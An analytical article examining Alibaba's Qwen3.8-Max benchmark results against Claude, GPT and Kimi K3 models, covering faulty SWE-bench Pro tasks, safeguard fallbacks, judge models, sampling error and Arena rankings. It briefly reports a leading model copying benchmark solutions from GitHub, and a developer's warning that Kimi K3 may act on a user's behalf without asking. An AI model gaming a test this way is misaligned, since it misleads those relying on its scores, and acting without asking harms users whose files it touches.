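Alibaba says it corrected faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks and then tested every model on the corrected version. This was sensible because the benchmark had many faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. In one faulty task, an agent that followed the instructions would report the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample".

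Such faults have a large effect on scores. Sol solved 95.5% of the 642 tasks in the repaired set, compared with 64.6% in Alibaba's table. The conditions differ in other ways too, and Dan and colleagues did not test Qwen3.8-Max, but faults in the tasks clearly caused many of the failures on the older version.

Alibaba's account of the re-runs is questionable because its scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, 80.0 and 69.2, are identical to those Anthropic published in June, before Alibaba's corrections. A re-run on a changed set of tasks would be unlikely to produce both scores again. It seems more likely that Alibaba kept Anthropic's scores, or that its corrections were too few to matter. If it kept them, Qwen3.8-Max had the easier test and probably trails both Claude models by more than the table shows.

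The way a developer looks for faulty tasks can also introduce bias. If Alibaba's engineers started with the tasks their own model had failed, they would find the faults that lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score but miss some that lowered only its rivals' scores. Alibaba doesn't explain how it found the faults or how many tasks it changed. The same concern applies to MathVision and CharXiv, two image benchmarks where Alibaba corrected a few wrong answers in the answer key.

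Agents can also cheat by finding the finished solution online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved, and that it solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site. Alibaba blocked downloads on NL2Repo-Bench to prevent such copying, which probably lowered its own model's score, or at least kept copying from inflating it. It mentions no such block for SWE-bench Pro.

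### How fallbacks affect Fable 5's scores

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower Fable 5's results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 took over. Qwen3.8-Max's 86.6 lies between the two scores, so Alibaba's model may have beaten the service that customers can buy but not the underlying model.

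If f is the share of tasks with a fallback, M the score Mythos 5 would get on those tasks and O the score after Opus 4.8 takes over, the fallbacks lower the total by

f × (M − O).

On Terminal-Bench, the loss was 3.7 points and fallbacks occurred on 20.9% of tasks (f = 0.209), so M − O was about 18 points if none of the loss was due to chance. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. At that rate, an 18-point difference would lower the score by only 1.4 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, so the loss was close to zero.

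Anthropic notes in its system card that fallback is off by default in the API, and the tester's choice of whether to turn it on can affect the score far more than the fallback itself does. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI got 93.2% for Fable 5 with fallbacks on and 55.6% when it counted refusals as failures. Alibaba's table lists 92.6%, so that test must have had fallbacks on. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, so the tie between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max may be partly due to Opus 4.8.

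Fallbacks are also likely on medical tests, because Anthropic's biology and chemistry filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic found that this lowered Fable 5's scores on a test of biology figures. In Alibaba's image table, Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 on three medical tests: SLAKE by 4.2 points, PMC-VQA by 3.0 and MedXpertQA-MM by 0.4. Fallbacks could account for some of those leads.

In at least two rows, Alibaba credited Fable 5 with a score that Anthropic had published for Mythos 5. For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic lists 64.5 for Mythos 5 and no score for Fable 5. For ScreenSpot Pro, Alibaba gives Fable 5 a score of 87.3, which is Mythos 5's score, although Alibaba's note attributes it to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. These substitutions make Fable 5 look slightly better than the version on sale is.

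They also distort the effect of tools on the exam. In Alibaba's table, tools appear to raise Fable 5's score by 11.2 points, from 53.3 to 64.5. But the lower figure matches a test by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with and without tools, the tools added only 5.5 points, raising its score from 59.0 to 64.5.

Repeating the tests now would not exactly reproduce the August scores. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated the biology filter on 6 August, three days after Alibaba published its tables. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

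### Judge models

A judge model may prefer work that resembles its own, but this should not have helped Qwen3.8-Max in the rows where Alibaba names the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 graded PaperBench, so any preference for Claude models would have favoured Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, yet Qwen3.8-Max won. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro graded PLawBench and $OneMillion-Bench, and no Gemini model competes in the text table. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded Vision2Web, a web-building test in the image table.

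The judge for QwenReactBench and QwenSVGBench is less reassuring, because Alibaba describes it only as "multimodal", so it could be a Qwen model. Qwen's launch post says that Qwen3.8-Max's training also used automatic grading of rendered pages. That may have trained the model to produce output that similar judges score highly, even if a person would see little improvement.

HealthBench scores can depend heavily on who runs the test. Alibaba measured Opus 4.8 at 52.4, while Anthropic got 59.3 for the same model. This 6.9-point gap is larger than Qwen3.8-Max's 4.9-point lead over Sol on the same benchmark. Alibaba doesn't name its HealthBench judge or explain its settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Alibaba also gives no score for Fable 5, although Anthropic had published a score of 62.7 for Mythos 5, higher than the 60.2 Alibaba reports for Qwen3.8-Max.

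### The five in-house benchmarks

A developer's own tests can favour its model even without cheating, because the same company decides which skills to train and which to measure, so the two tend to match. For example, QwenQoderBench measures how well a model works in Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool. Unlike OpenAI, Alibaba has good reason to train its models for Qoder.

Qwen3.8-Max beat Sol in four of these five in-house tests, which looks suspicious but could be luck. If it were as likely to win an in-house test as it was to win one of the other untied rows (9 of 22), it would win at least four of five about 9% of the time.

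The harness is another possible reason. Judging by Alibaba's notes, Sol ran in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench and QwenReactBench, and Qwen3.8-Max won all four. Sol ran in Codex on Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, and won both. Three of the four Claude Code tests are Alibaba's own, so these results can't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of who designed the test. If Alibaba's note on DeepSWE applies to every model, Sol won that test easily without Codex, which is evidence against a simple harness explanation.

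Output limits may also have affected the results. On QwenSWEBench and QwenQoderBench, Alibaba capped output at 32,768 tokens, a quarter of what it allowed on Terminal-Bench. A model that thinks at length, as Sol does at its "max" setting, could reach the cap before finishing an answer. The notes don't show whether this ever happened.

The in-house tests did little to help Qwen3.8-Max against Fable 5. It beat Fable 5 on only one of them, QwenSVGBench, by 23 Elo points, which corresponds to the judge preferring its drawings about 53% of the time.

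### The choice of rivals

Alibaba's tables compare Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5. On the day Qwen3.8-Max launched, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) described Opus 5 as already on Arena's coding leaderboard. In *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-Max来了！* (2026) ("Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is here!"), it also reported that Qwen3.8-Max cost 40% as much as Opus 5 for input and 24% as much for output. Alibaba's tables don't show how Qwen3.8-Max's scores compare with those of the newer, more expensive Claude model.

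The difference matters because Opus 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8. In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench results, Opus 5 scored 84.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 71.9%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 came within half a point of Fable 5 on CursorBench, a coding test, at less than half the cost. Qwen3.8-Max would probably have lost to Opus 5 on most rows, as it did to Fable 5, instead of winning about two in three, as it did against Opus 4.8.

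Timing may excuse the omission, since running dozens of benchmarks takes a while and a developer can't add every rival that appears shortly before a launch. Opus 4.8 was also useful in the tables because it answered Fable 5's flagged requests. Even so, readers might have wrongly assumed it was Anthropic's latest Opus model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February, so it is harder to defend as a measure of Google's progress by August. Anthropic's June system card gives scores for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash on four tests, and Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on all of them, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. Qwen3.8-Max's average lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the image table would probably have been smaller against Flash, though it might not have disappeared.

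Alibaba was more even-handed in choosing which results to publish. It reported more losses than wins against both Fable 5 and Sol, and included NL2Repo-Bench, where its model trails even Opus 4.8 by a wide margin. It also labelled its in-house tests and gave harnesses, time limits and numbers of runs for many rows, and most of the objections here depend on those notes.

### What a 0.7-point gap on SkillsBench is worth

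A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks its designers might have chosen, so a different sample would give a different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a test of N tasks on which a model scores p, it is at most about

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N).

Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.2 on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, so the formula gives an error of √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 87) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points. This is the upper limit, which applies if the model passes some tasks in all three runs and fails the rest in all three. If it passes some tasks in only one or two runs, the task scores are less spread out and the error is smaller.

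Other small benchmarks have errors of a similar size. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to the software company Vellum.

Fable 5's standard error is about the same. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 87 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9 points, about ten times a gap of 0.7 points.

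But both models took the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. If the sample happens to include many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. Tasks that both models pass or both fail cancel out, leaving only those where the results differ. With one run per task and models of nearly equal strength, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√D ÷ N,

where D is the number of tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If D were 12, the error would be √12 ÷ 87 ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points instead of 6.9. Even if the models disagreed on only four tasks, it would be 2.3 points, still more than three times the gap between them. Three runs per task would reduce these figures somewhat.

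SkillsBench therefore can't show which of the two models is better. Sol's 3.3-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is also uncertain. Alibaba could have given readers a better estimate by publishing the models' results for each task, which would show how often they differed.

Sampling error is less likely to explain large gaps on large benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks. If Alibaba used all of them, the standard error of the gap between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max is about 2.3 points, even without the reduction from testing both models on the same tasks. Fable 5 leads by 12.3 points, more than five times that standard error.

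## How does it compare with Kimi K3, which Alibaba's tables leave out?

Kimi K3 is probably better at coding and long tasks, and Qwen3.8-Max is probably better at understanding images. Alibaba's tables don't include Kimi K3, so this comparison relies on each company's tests of its own model, with Kimi K3's scores taken from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The two sets of results have 23 rows in common. Kimi K3 leads in nine of the 11 rows for text, coding and office work, and Qwen3.8-Max leads in 11 of the 12 for images, video and computer use.

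### Where the claim of a win came from

On 3 August, Bloomberg reported that Qwen3.8-Max "ranks higher on several benchmarks" than Kimi K3. The story named no benchmark and did not attribute the statement to Alibaba. Kanchwala (2026), in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet*, repeated the claim and credited Bloomberg, then listed the rivals in Alibaba's charts, which did not include Kimi K3. Nearly four hours later, Nusca presented the claim as Alibaba's own and called the benchmarks "key". AsiaOne's *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date* (2026) compared only the models' sizes in its headline.

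Alibaba may have told reporters that its model was ahead, but its press release didn't mention Kimi K3. The release did cite Arena rankings, and *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* reports that Qwen3.8-Max was the top Chinese model for text there at launch. The claim could have been based on that ranking.

A later report, *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max，前端编程能力领先Kimi K3* ("Alibaba updates flagship model Qwen3.8-Max, ahead of Kimi K3 in front-end coding") (杨, 2026), did name its evidence, Arena's ranking for web development. But that ranking was for Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the September version, so it can't support a claim made in August.

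Alibaba almost certainly had Kimi K3's scores when it made its tables. On four image tests with a code tool, Qwen's launch post gives Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 the same scores Moonshot had published on 16 July. Separate test runs would be very unlikely to match on all 12 scores. Alibaba's notes on Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE also closely follow Moonshot's wording.

Alibaba therefore probably chose to leave Kimi K3 out. The omission made the text table look better, but it also removed a rival that Qwen3.8-Max would have beaten in most rows of the image table. Alibaba may simply have wanted to compare Qwen3.8-Max only with American models and its own earlier ones, since both tables also leave out GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

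### Text, coding and office work

Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at "max", its highest reasoning effort. Alibaba's notes don't give the effort setting for Qwen3.8-Max, but its default is also its highest, so effort probably matches in every row. The harnesses often differ. Kimi Code in the table is Moonshot's own coding harness.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Harness (Kimi K3; Qwen) | Version or task set | Does the lead hold up? |
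|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 56.6 | Kimi Code; Claude Code | Both 1.1 | Yes |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 73.5 | Kimi Code; Claude Code | Scores calculated on different dates | Probably |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 48.3 | 41.0 | Kimi Code; Claude Code | Apparently the same | Probably |
| Toolathlon Verified | 76.5 | 72.5 | Not stated | Apparently the same | Uncertain |
| AutomationBench | 30.8 | 27.3 | Official setup; not stated | Same 600 tasks | Uncertain |
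| Terminal-Bench | 88.3 | 86.6 | Kimi Code; Claude Code | Both 2.1 | No |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | 28.3 | 27.0 | Kimi Code; not stated | Possibly different | No |
| JobBench | 54.3 | 53.4 | Not stated | Apparently the same | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | None needed | Same | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.5 | 43.6 | None needed | Settings may differ | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 56.0 | 56.2 | Tools may differ | Settings may differ | No |

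DeepSWE, which tests models on fresh tasks in existing software projects, is the best evidence that Kimi K3 is ahead, because the two models can be compared in the same harness. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 on the official leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent. Alibaba tried Qwen3.8-Max in both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, and reports that it did best in Claude Code, with 56.6. Qwen3.8-Max therefore scored no higher than 56.6 with mini-SWE-agent, so Kimi K3 leads by at least 10.7 points in that harness, or about 12 of the 113 tasks.

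The standard error of this gap is at most about 6.4 points, and probably lower because both models were tested on the same tasks. For example, if their results differed on 30 of the 113 tasks, the standard error would be √30 ÷ 113, or 4.8 points, which is less than half the gap. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

On FrontierSWE, the test of very long projects, the raw scores aren't directly comparable. Moonshot calculated its "dominance scores" from results available on 16 July, and Alibaba used results from 3 August. Between those dates, Fable 5 rose from 86.6 to 88.8 and Opus 4.8 from 66.7 to 70.0. It is fairer to compare each model with the scores those two had on the same date. Kimi K3 was 5.4 points behind Fable 5 and 14.5 ahead of Opus 4.8, while Qwen3.8-Max was 15.3 behind and 3.5 ahead. By this measure, Kimi K3 leads Qwen3.8-Max by about 10 or 11 points, more than the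 7.7 in the table.

Moonshot's card also includes a FrontierSWE score for Sol, which Alibaba's table lacks. Moonshot measured Sol at 71.3 in July, 4.6 points above Opus 4.8, which would put Sol about level with Qwen3.8-Max.

Kimi K3's use of its own harness probably doesn't explain these leads. On DeepSWE, it scored only 0.2 points higher in Kimi Code than in mini-SWE-agent. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, Moonshot's in-house test, it scored slightly higher in Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9). Time limits could still affect the MLS-Bench-Lite comparison, since Alibaba gave its model five hours per task and Moonshot doesn't state a limit.

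The office and tool-use results are much less certain, partly because Moonshot changed some of them. Moonshot AI's July launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed Kimi K3 at 73.2 on Toolathlon and 52.9 on JobBench. The later card lists 76.5 and 54.3, with no explanation for the change. With the July scores, Kimi K3's Toolathlon lead would shrink from 4.0 points to 0.7, and Qwen3.8-Max would win JobBench by 0.5. The AutomationBench lead is 21 tasks out of 600, which is suggestive but could be due to chance.

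The remaining gaps are too small to matter. Kimi K3's lead on Terminal-Bench is about one and a half tasks, and Alibaba's five-hour limit may have helped Qwen3.8-Max. On GPQA Diamond, the difference is fewer than two questions. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Moonshot lists Opus 4.8 at 49.8 and Alibaba lists it at 45.7, so the 0.1-point difference between Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max isn't meaningful.

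Moonshot's card gives Fable 5 a questionable 88.0 on Terminal-Bench, up from 84.6 in the launch post. The higher score would put Fable 5 ahead of Qwen3.8-Max and undo Alibaba's best-known coding win. Although the card still credits Artificial Analysis, 88.0 is Anthropic's score for Mythos 5, so Moonshot may have copied the wrong figure.

Moonshot gives no SWE-bench Pro score for Kimi K3. Labellerr's *Qwen3.8 Max vs GPT-5.6 Sol & Kimi K3* (2026) lists it at 63.2, behind Qwen3.8-Max, but the article is unreliable. It gives Kimi K3 32 billion active parameters instead of Moonshot's figure of 104 billion, a context of 256,000 tokens instead of about a million, and 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified instead of 84.8.

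### Images, video and computer use

Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score with a code tool.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Possible differences in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with code tool | 85.7 | 91.3 | None stated |
| PerceptionBench | 58.5 | 63.5 | None stated |
| ZeroBench | 23.0 / 41.0 | 24.0 / 49.0 | None stated |
| CharXiv | 84.8 / 91.3 | 88.4 / 93.5 | Alibaba corrected some answers |
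| MathVision | 94.3 / 97.8 | 95.2 / 97.7 | Alibaba corrected some answers |
| WorldVQA | 51.0 | 53.2 | Moonshot used a variant called ForceAnswer |
| OmniDocBench | 91.1 | 92.1 | Alibaba used version 1.5; Moonshot gives none |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.6 | 82.3 | None stated |
| VideoMME (with subtitles) | 90.0 | 90.4 | None stated |
| MMVU | 82.1 | 82.4 | Results for Opus 4.8 differ widely |
| OSWorld-Verified | 84.8 | 86.1 | Harnesses not stated |
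| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 58.3 | 46.7 | Releases and harnesses not stated |

Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 by five points on PerceptionBench, a test built by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. If Moonshot's choice of questions favoured either model, it was probably Kimi K3. However, Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max on the test and took the other models' scores from the benchmark's published report, so the two companies may have used different settings.

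The BabyVision and ZeroBench leads are also large enough to suggest a real advantage. With a code tool, Qwen3.8-Max scored eight points higher than Kimi K3 on ZeroBench, which gives a model credit for a question if any of its five attempts is correct.

Most of Qwen3.8-Max's other wins over Kimi K3 are small compared with the differences between Alibaba's and Moonshot's scores for the same model. The clearest case is MMVU, which tests understanding of expert-level videos. Qwen3.8-Max leads Kimi K3 by 0.3 points, but Alibaba measured Opus 4.8 at 67.4 and Moonshot measured it at 79.2, a gap of 11.8 points. On MathVision without tools, Qwen3.8-Max leads by 0.9 points, and the two companies' scores for Sol differ by five.

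The computer-use results follow the same pattern as the coding ones. Qwen3.8-Max leads by 1.3 points, or about five tasks, on OSWorld-Verified, where most tasks take a person a few minutes. Kimi K3 leads by 11.6 points on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks are much longer. Moonshot doesn't say whether its OSWorld 2.0 score includes partial credit, but it must, because its scores for Fable 5 and Sol match the partial-credit scores in Alibaba's table. The match also suggests that both companies compared their models with the same published results, although they may have run their own models on different releases of the test.

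Bloomberg's wording was literally true, because Qwen3.8-Max scores higher than Kimi K3 in 13 of the 23 shared rows. But 11 of those wins involve images, video or a computer screen, and the other two, in text, are by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Readers who took the claim to mean that Alibaba had the better coding model would have been wrong on the available numbers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tested both models itself, also put Kimi K3 slightly ahead overall.

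### Choosing between the two downloads

The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max lacks the model's main advantage over Kimi K3 because it can't take images. Kimi K3's weights include a 401-million-parameter component for processing images. A hospital that wants to analyse scans on its own computers, for example, could use Kimi K3 but not the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max.

Kimi K3 is the larger model but may need less memory. Moonshot trained it to work with weights stored in about four bits each, so they take up roughly

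2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is slightly larger, but still well below the 2.4 terabytes that Alibaba's model needs at eight bits per weight. Users could also compress Alibaba's model to four bits, but a model may lose accuracy if its developer didn't train it for that. Kimi K3 is still far too large for an ordinary server, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips.

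Kimi K3 also handles about a million tokens of context without modification, unlike the open Qwen model. Each company wrote its own licence instead of using a standard open-source one. The licences affect which companies can sell access to the models, and so how easily customers can rent them from someone other than the developer. Qwen3.8-Max costs less per token through the developers' own APIs. Alibaba charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3.

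People who run Kimi K3 in their own software may not get the results on Moonshot AI's model card. The model must be given all of its earlier reasoning at each step, and Moonshot warns that its output can become "highly unstable" if the software leaves any out. Moonshot also warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Continuing without asking may help an agent on a benchmark but cause problems when it works on a company's real files.

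## What do the Arena rankings show?

When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, visitors to Arena liked it almost as much as any other model. It ranked fifth for text, second for images and fourth for front-end coding. On each board, its score implied that the leader would beat it only 52 or 53 times in 100. By late November it had dropped out of the top 15 for text. The rankings are a useful check on Alibaba's own tests because the public casts the votes, but they are a poor guide to performance on long or specialised work.

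### From votes to scores

Arena began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site then reveals the names. According to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, votes cast after the reveal don't count, and a model typically needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Contrary Research put the total at more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on its text board alone.

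On the front-end board, the two models each build a web page or small application. The site runs the code in a sandbox and shows the visitor the result, including any errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each model a strength s and assumes that

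chance that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B).

Arena then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the usual scale, a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points more. A lead of d points therefore predicts a win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), the same formula as for the Elo scores on QwenReactBench. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* notes that a language model stays the same over time, while a chess player's skill may change. Arena can therefore fit all the votes at once instead of updating the scores after each contest.

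The method can compare two models that have never been paired directly. Suppose A beats C in 60% of their contests and B beats C in 55%. The odds of beating C are then 1.5 to 1 for A and about 1.22 to 1 for B. Dividing 1.5 by 1.22 gives A odds of roughly 1.23 to 1 against B, or a 55% chance of winning. This only works if people's preferences can be ranked on a single scale. Otherwise, a model with long, careful answers might beat C easily and still lose to B.

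Arena also corrects for some habits of its voters. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with one model into contests between two. In these contests, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), visitors tended to favour the answer on the left. Models also did better when the earlier replies in the chat came from the same company. To remove such an effect, Arena adds a term to the calculation:

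log-odds that A wins = a − b + c × x,

where a and b are the logarithms of the two strengths, x records whether the condition applies, and c is the size of the effect, which the computer estimates from the votes. The strengths then reflect how often each model would win without that advantage.

### The ranks at launch

Alibaba announced the three ranks on 3 August, and Arena says the model joined those boards on 2 August. A ranking on a fourth board, where models build a web page from a picture, followed on 4 August. The text score below comes from Daily News' *Qwen 3.8-Max Enters Top 5 in LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard* (2026), the vision and front-end scores from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and the last row from Daily News' *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Secures Second Place in Image-to-WebDev Arena*.

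| Board | Qwen3.8-Max's rank | Score | Leader | Gap | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5th | 1,496 | Fable 5 | 13 | 52% |
| Vision | 2nd | 1,301 | Fable 5 (1,315) | 14 | 52% |
| Front-end coding | 4th | 1,667 | Claude Opus 5, max effort (1,686) | 19 | 53% |
| Web page from a picture | 2nd | 1,631 | Claude Opus 5, max effort | 39 | 56% |

In text, Kimi K3 was 13th, and ChinaTechNews described Qwen3.8-Max as the highest-placed Chinese model. On Arena's coding list, however, Kimi K3 was sixth and Qwen3.8-Max eighth on 10 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026). Kimi K3 also led in front-end coding with 1,675 points, but with an eight-point lead it would be expected to win only 51% of the time. These votes agree with the two companies' own tests, in which Kimi K3 did better on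 coding.

The vision rank supports what Alibaba's tables show about images. Qwen3.8-Max ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already on that board. Sol ran at "xhigh" effort on Arena and at "max" in Alibaba's tables, so the two comparisons with Sol are not quite the same. The rank applies only to the version that Alibaba serves through its API, since the open weights can't take images.

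Front-end coding is one of the few areas where Qwen3.8-Max did better on an outside test than on Alibaba's own. On launch day, 量子位 reported that it ranked above both Fable 5 and Opus 5 at "high" effort in Arena's front-end ranking. On QwenReactBench, Alibaba's in-house test of web projects, Fable 5 had finished 46 points ahead of it. That test used a language model as the judge instead of a person, and Fable 5 may have run at a different effort.

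Voters also preferred Qwen3.8-Max to its predecessor by a wide margin. Qwen3.7-Max had 1,530 points on the front-end board that Arena (2026) published on 19 June. Qwen3.8-Max scored 137 points higher, which means it should win about 69% of matchups between the two. The scale may have shifted a little between the dates of the two scores, but hardly enough to affect this comparison.

### How certain is a rank?

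Arena publishes a margin of error for each score, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the launch scores without margins or vote counts, but earlier editions of the boards show the usual sizes:

| Board and date | Votes for the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end, 12 February 2026 | 1,625 | ±17 |
| Front-end, 12 February 2026 | 9,892 | ±8 |
| Vision, 13 March 2026 | 2,922 | ±13 |
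| Vision, 13 March 2026 | 6,186 | ±10 |
| Vision, 13 March 2026 | 13,037 | ±8 |

The margin falls roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many. A newly listed model might have a margin of ±15 and an established rival ±8. The margin on the gap between them would then be

√(15² + 8²) = 17 points.

That is more than Fable 5's 14-point lead in vision and twice Kimi K3's eight-point lead in front-end coding. Opus 5's 19-point lead is only slightly larger, and Opus 5 was also new, having joined the board on 27 July. Even Fable 5's vision score was based on little more than a month of votes, because Arena had discarded all votes from before 1 July.

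Along with each model's rank, Arena publishes the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. On the March vision board (Arena, 2026), the second-place model could have ranked anywhere from first to fifth. On the February front-end board (Arena, 2026), the sixth-place model could have ranked anywhere from fourth to 11th. Qwen3.8-Max's fifth place in text is therefore best read as somewhere in the top ten.

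Its rivals' reported scores also changed. Daily News' *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Reaches #4 on Frontend Code Arena Leaderboard* gave Opus 5 at max effort 1,705 points on launch day, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave it 1,686 later in August. Daily News is an aggregator and may have made a mistake, but a 19-point drop is plausible because Opus 5 had been on the leaderboard for only about a week and had few votes. At the launch-day scores, Opus 5 would beat Qwen3.8-Max 55% of the time instead of 53%.

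### One model in several places

Arena ranks each effort setting of a model separately. On 27 July, for example, it added Opus 5 at "high" and Opus 5 at "max" to the text, vision and code boards. Two settings of one model usually have similar scores, so they often rank close together, and a rival just below both drops two places because of one model. In the text ranking of 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 held seventh and 13th place and Claude Opus 4.7 held 10th and 14th, so the top 15 places contained 13 models.

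Counting each model once, at its best setting, would be fairer to developers that enter a single version. But customers pay for a particular setting, and higher effort costs more and takes longer, so a buyer who can afford only "high" needs to know how that setting performs.

A model's rank can also change when its score does not. Between the launch and 10 August, Qwen3.8-Max's text score rose by one point, to 1,497, but its rank fell from fifth to sixth. A week later it was eighth, according to Daily News' *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026). Many models have nearly the same score, so a few points or one new entry can move a model several places.

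### First place in September

Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the version Alibaba trained further for coding and office work, joined the front-end board at the start of September. Alibaba said it scored 1,691 points and ranked first, TechNode reported. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, it led Opus 5 at max effort by three points, Kimi K3 by 17 and the August version by 22.

The 22-point gain means that voters would choose the new version over the old one about 53% of the time. The lead over Opus 5 means almost nothing, because three points predict a win rate of 50.4%. To tell a true win rate p from an even match with reasonable confidence, two models need to meet about

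n = 1 ÷ (p − 0.5)²

times, which is the number at which the difference equals two standard errors. For Opus 5's 19-point lead in August, n is about 1,300. For a three-point lead, it is about 54,000. In June the whole front-end board had 391,241 votes for 90 models. Since each vote involves two models, that is an average of about 8,700 per model, spread over all its opponents. Indirect comparisons add some information, but nowhere near enough to settle a gap of three points. The two models were tied.

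杨 also reported that on Arena's chart of score against price that same week, the new version cost an average of $5 per million tokens and outscored every more expensive model. Any model ranked first would do the same. Arena's average assumes three output tokens for every input token, so prices of $2 for input and $6 for output give (2 + 3 × 6) ÷ 4 = $5. The same weighting gives $40 for Fable 5. The average does not account for how many tokens a model writes for each task.

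The September version soon lost first place, and a weekly summary from early that month, Daily News' *Chinese AI Models Surge in Arena Rankings*, listed it fourth. Arena had added it to the board on 1 September, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and GPT-6 Astra on 5 September. Some or all of these three probably overtook it, though new votes may also have lowered its score. By late October the board also included Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Arena's log to 26 October lists the September version only for coding, so it had no text or vision rank to compare with the August model's.

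### Where it stood in November

On 22 November, Qwen3.8-Max was outside the top 15 of the 427 models on Arena's text board. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. Qwen3.8-Max was therefore at least 34 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, which would beat it at least 55% of the time.

Most of this drop in rank is due to new competition. Arena added at least nine of the top 15 models after Qwen3.8-Max, including three versions of Gemini 4 and two newer versions of Fable. Qwen3.8-Max's score must also have fallen, since its earlier 1,497 points would still have earned 13th place. Fable 5 fell from about 1,509 points at the Qwen launch to 1,504 in November, so scores in general may have dropped slightly. A similar drop would have put Qwen3.8-Max at about 1,492, just outside the top 15.

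Qwen3.8-Max had no special price advantage in text either. It was not among the ten models on Arena's list of the best scores for the money, which included cheap models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

### What a vote can't measure

An Arena visitor who asks about a tax rule usually doesn't know the rule, so a confident wrong answer can win their vote. Visitors who ask for a web page can see whether the buttons work, but not whether another programmer could maintain the code. This helps explain why Qwen3.8-Max could rank above Fable 5 in front-end coding but trail it by 12.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, where models repair large existing projects and hidden tests check the result.

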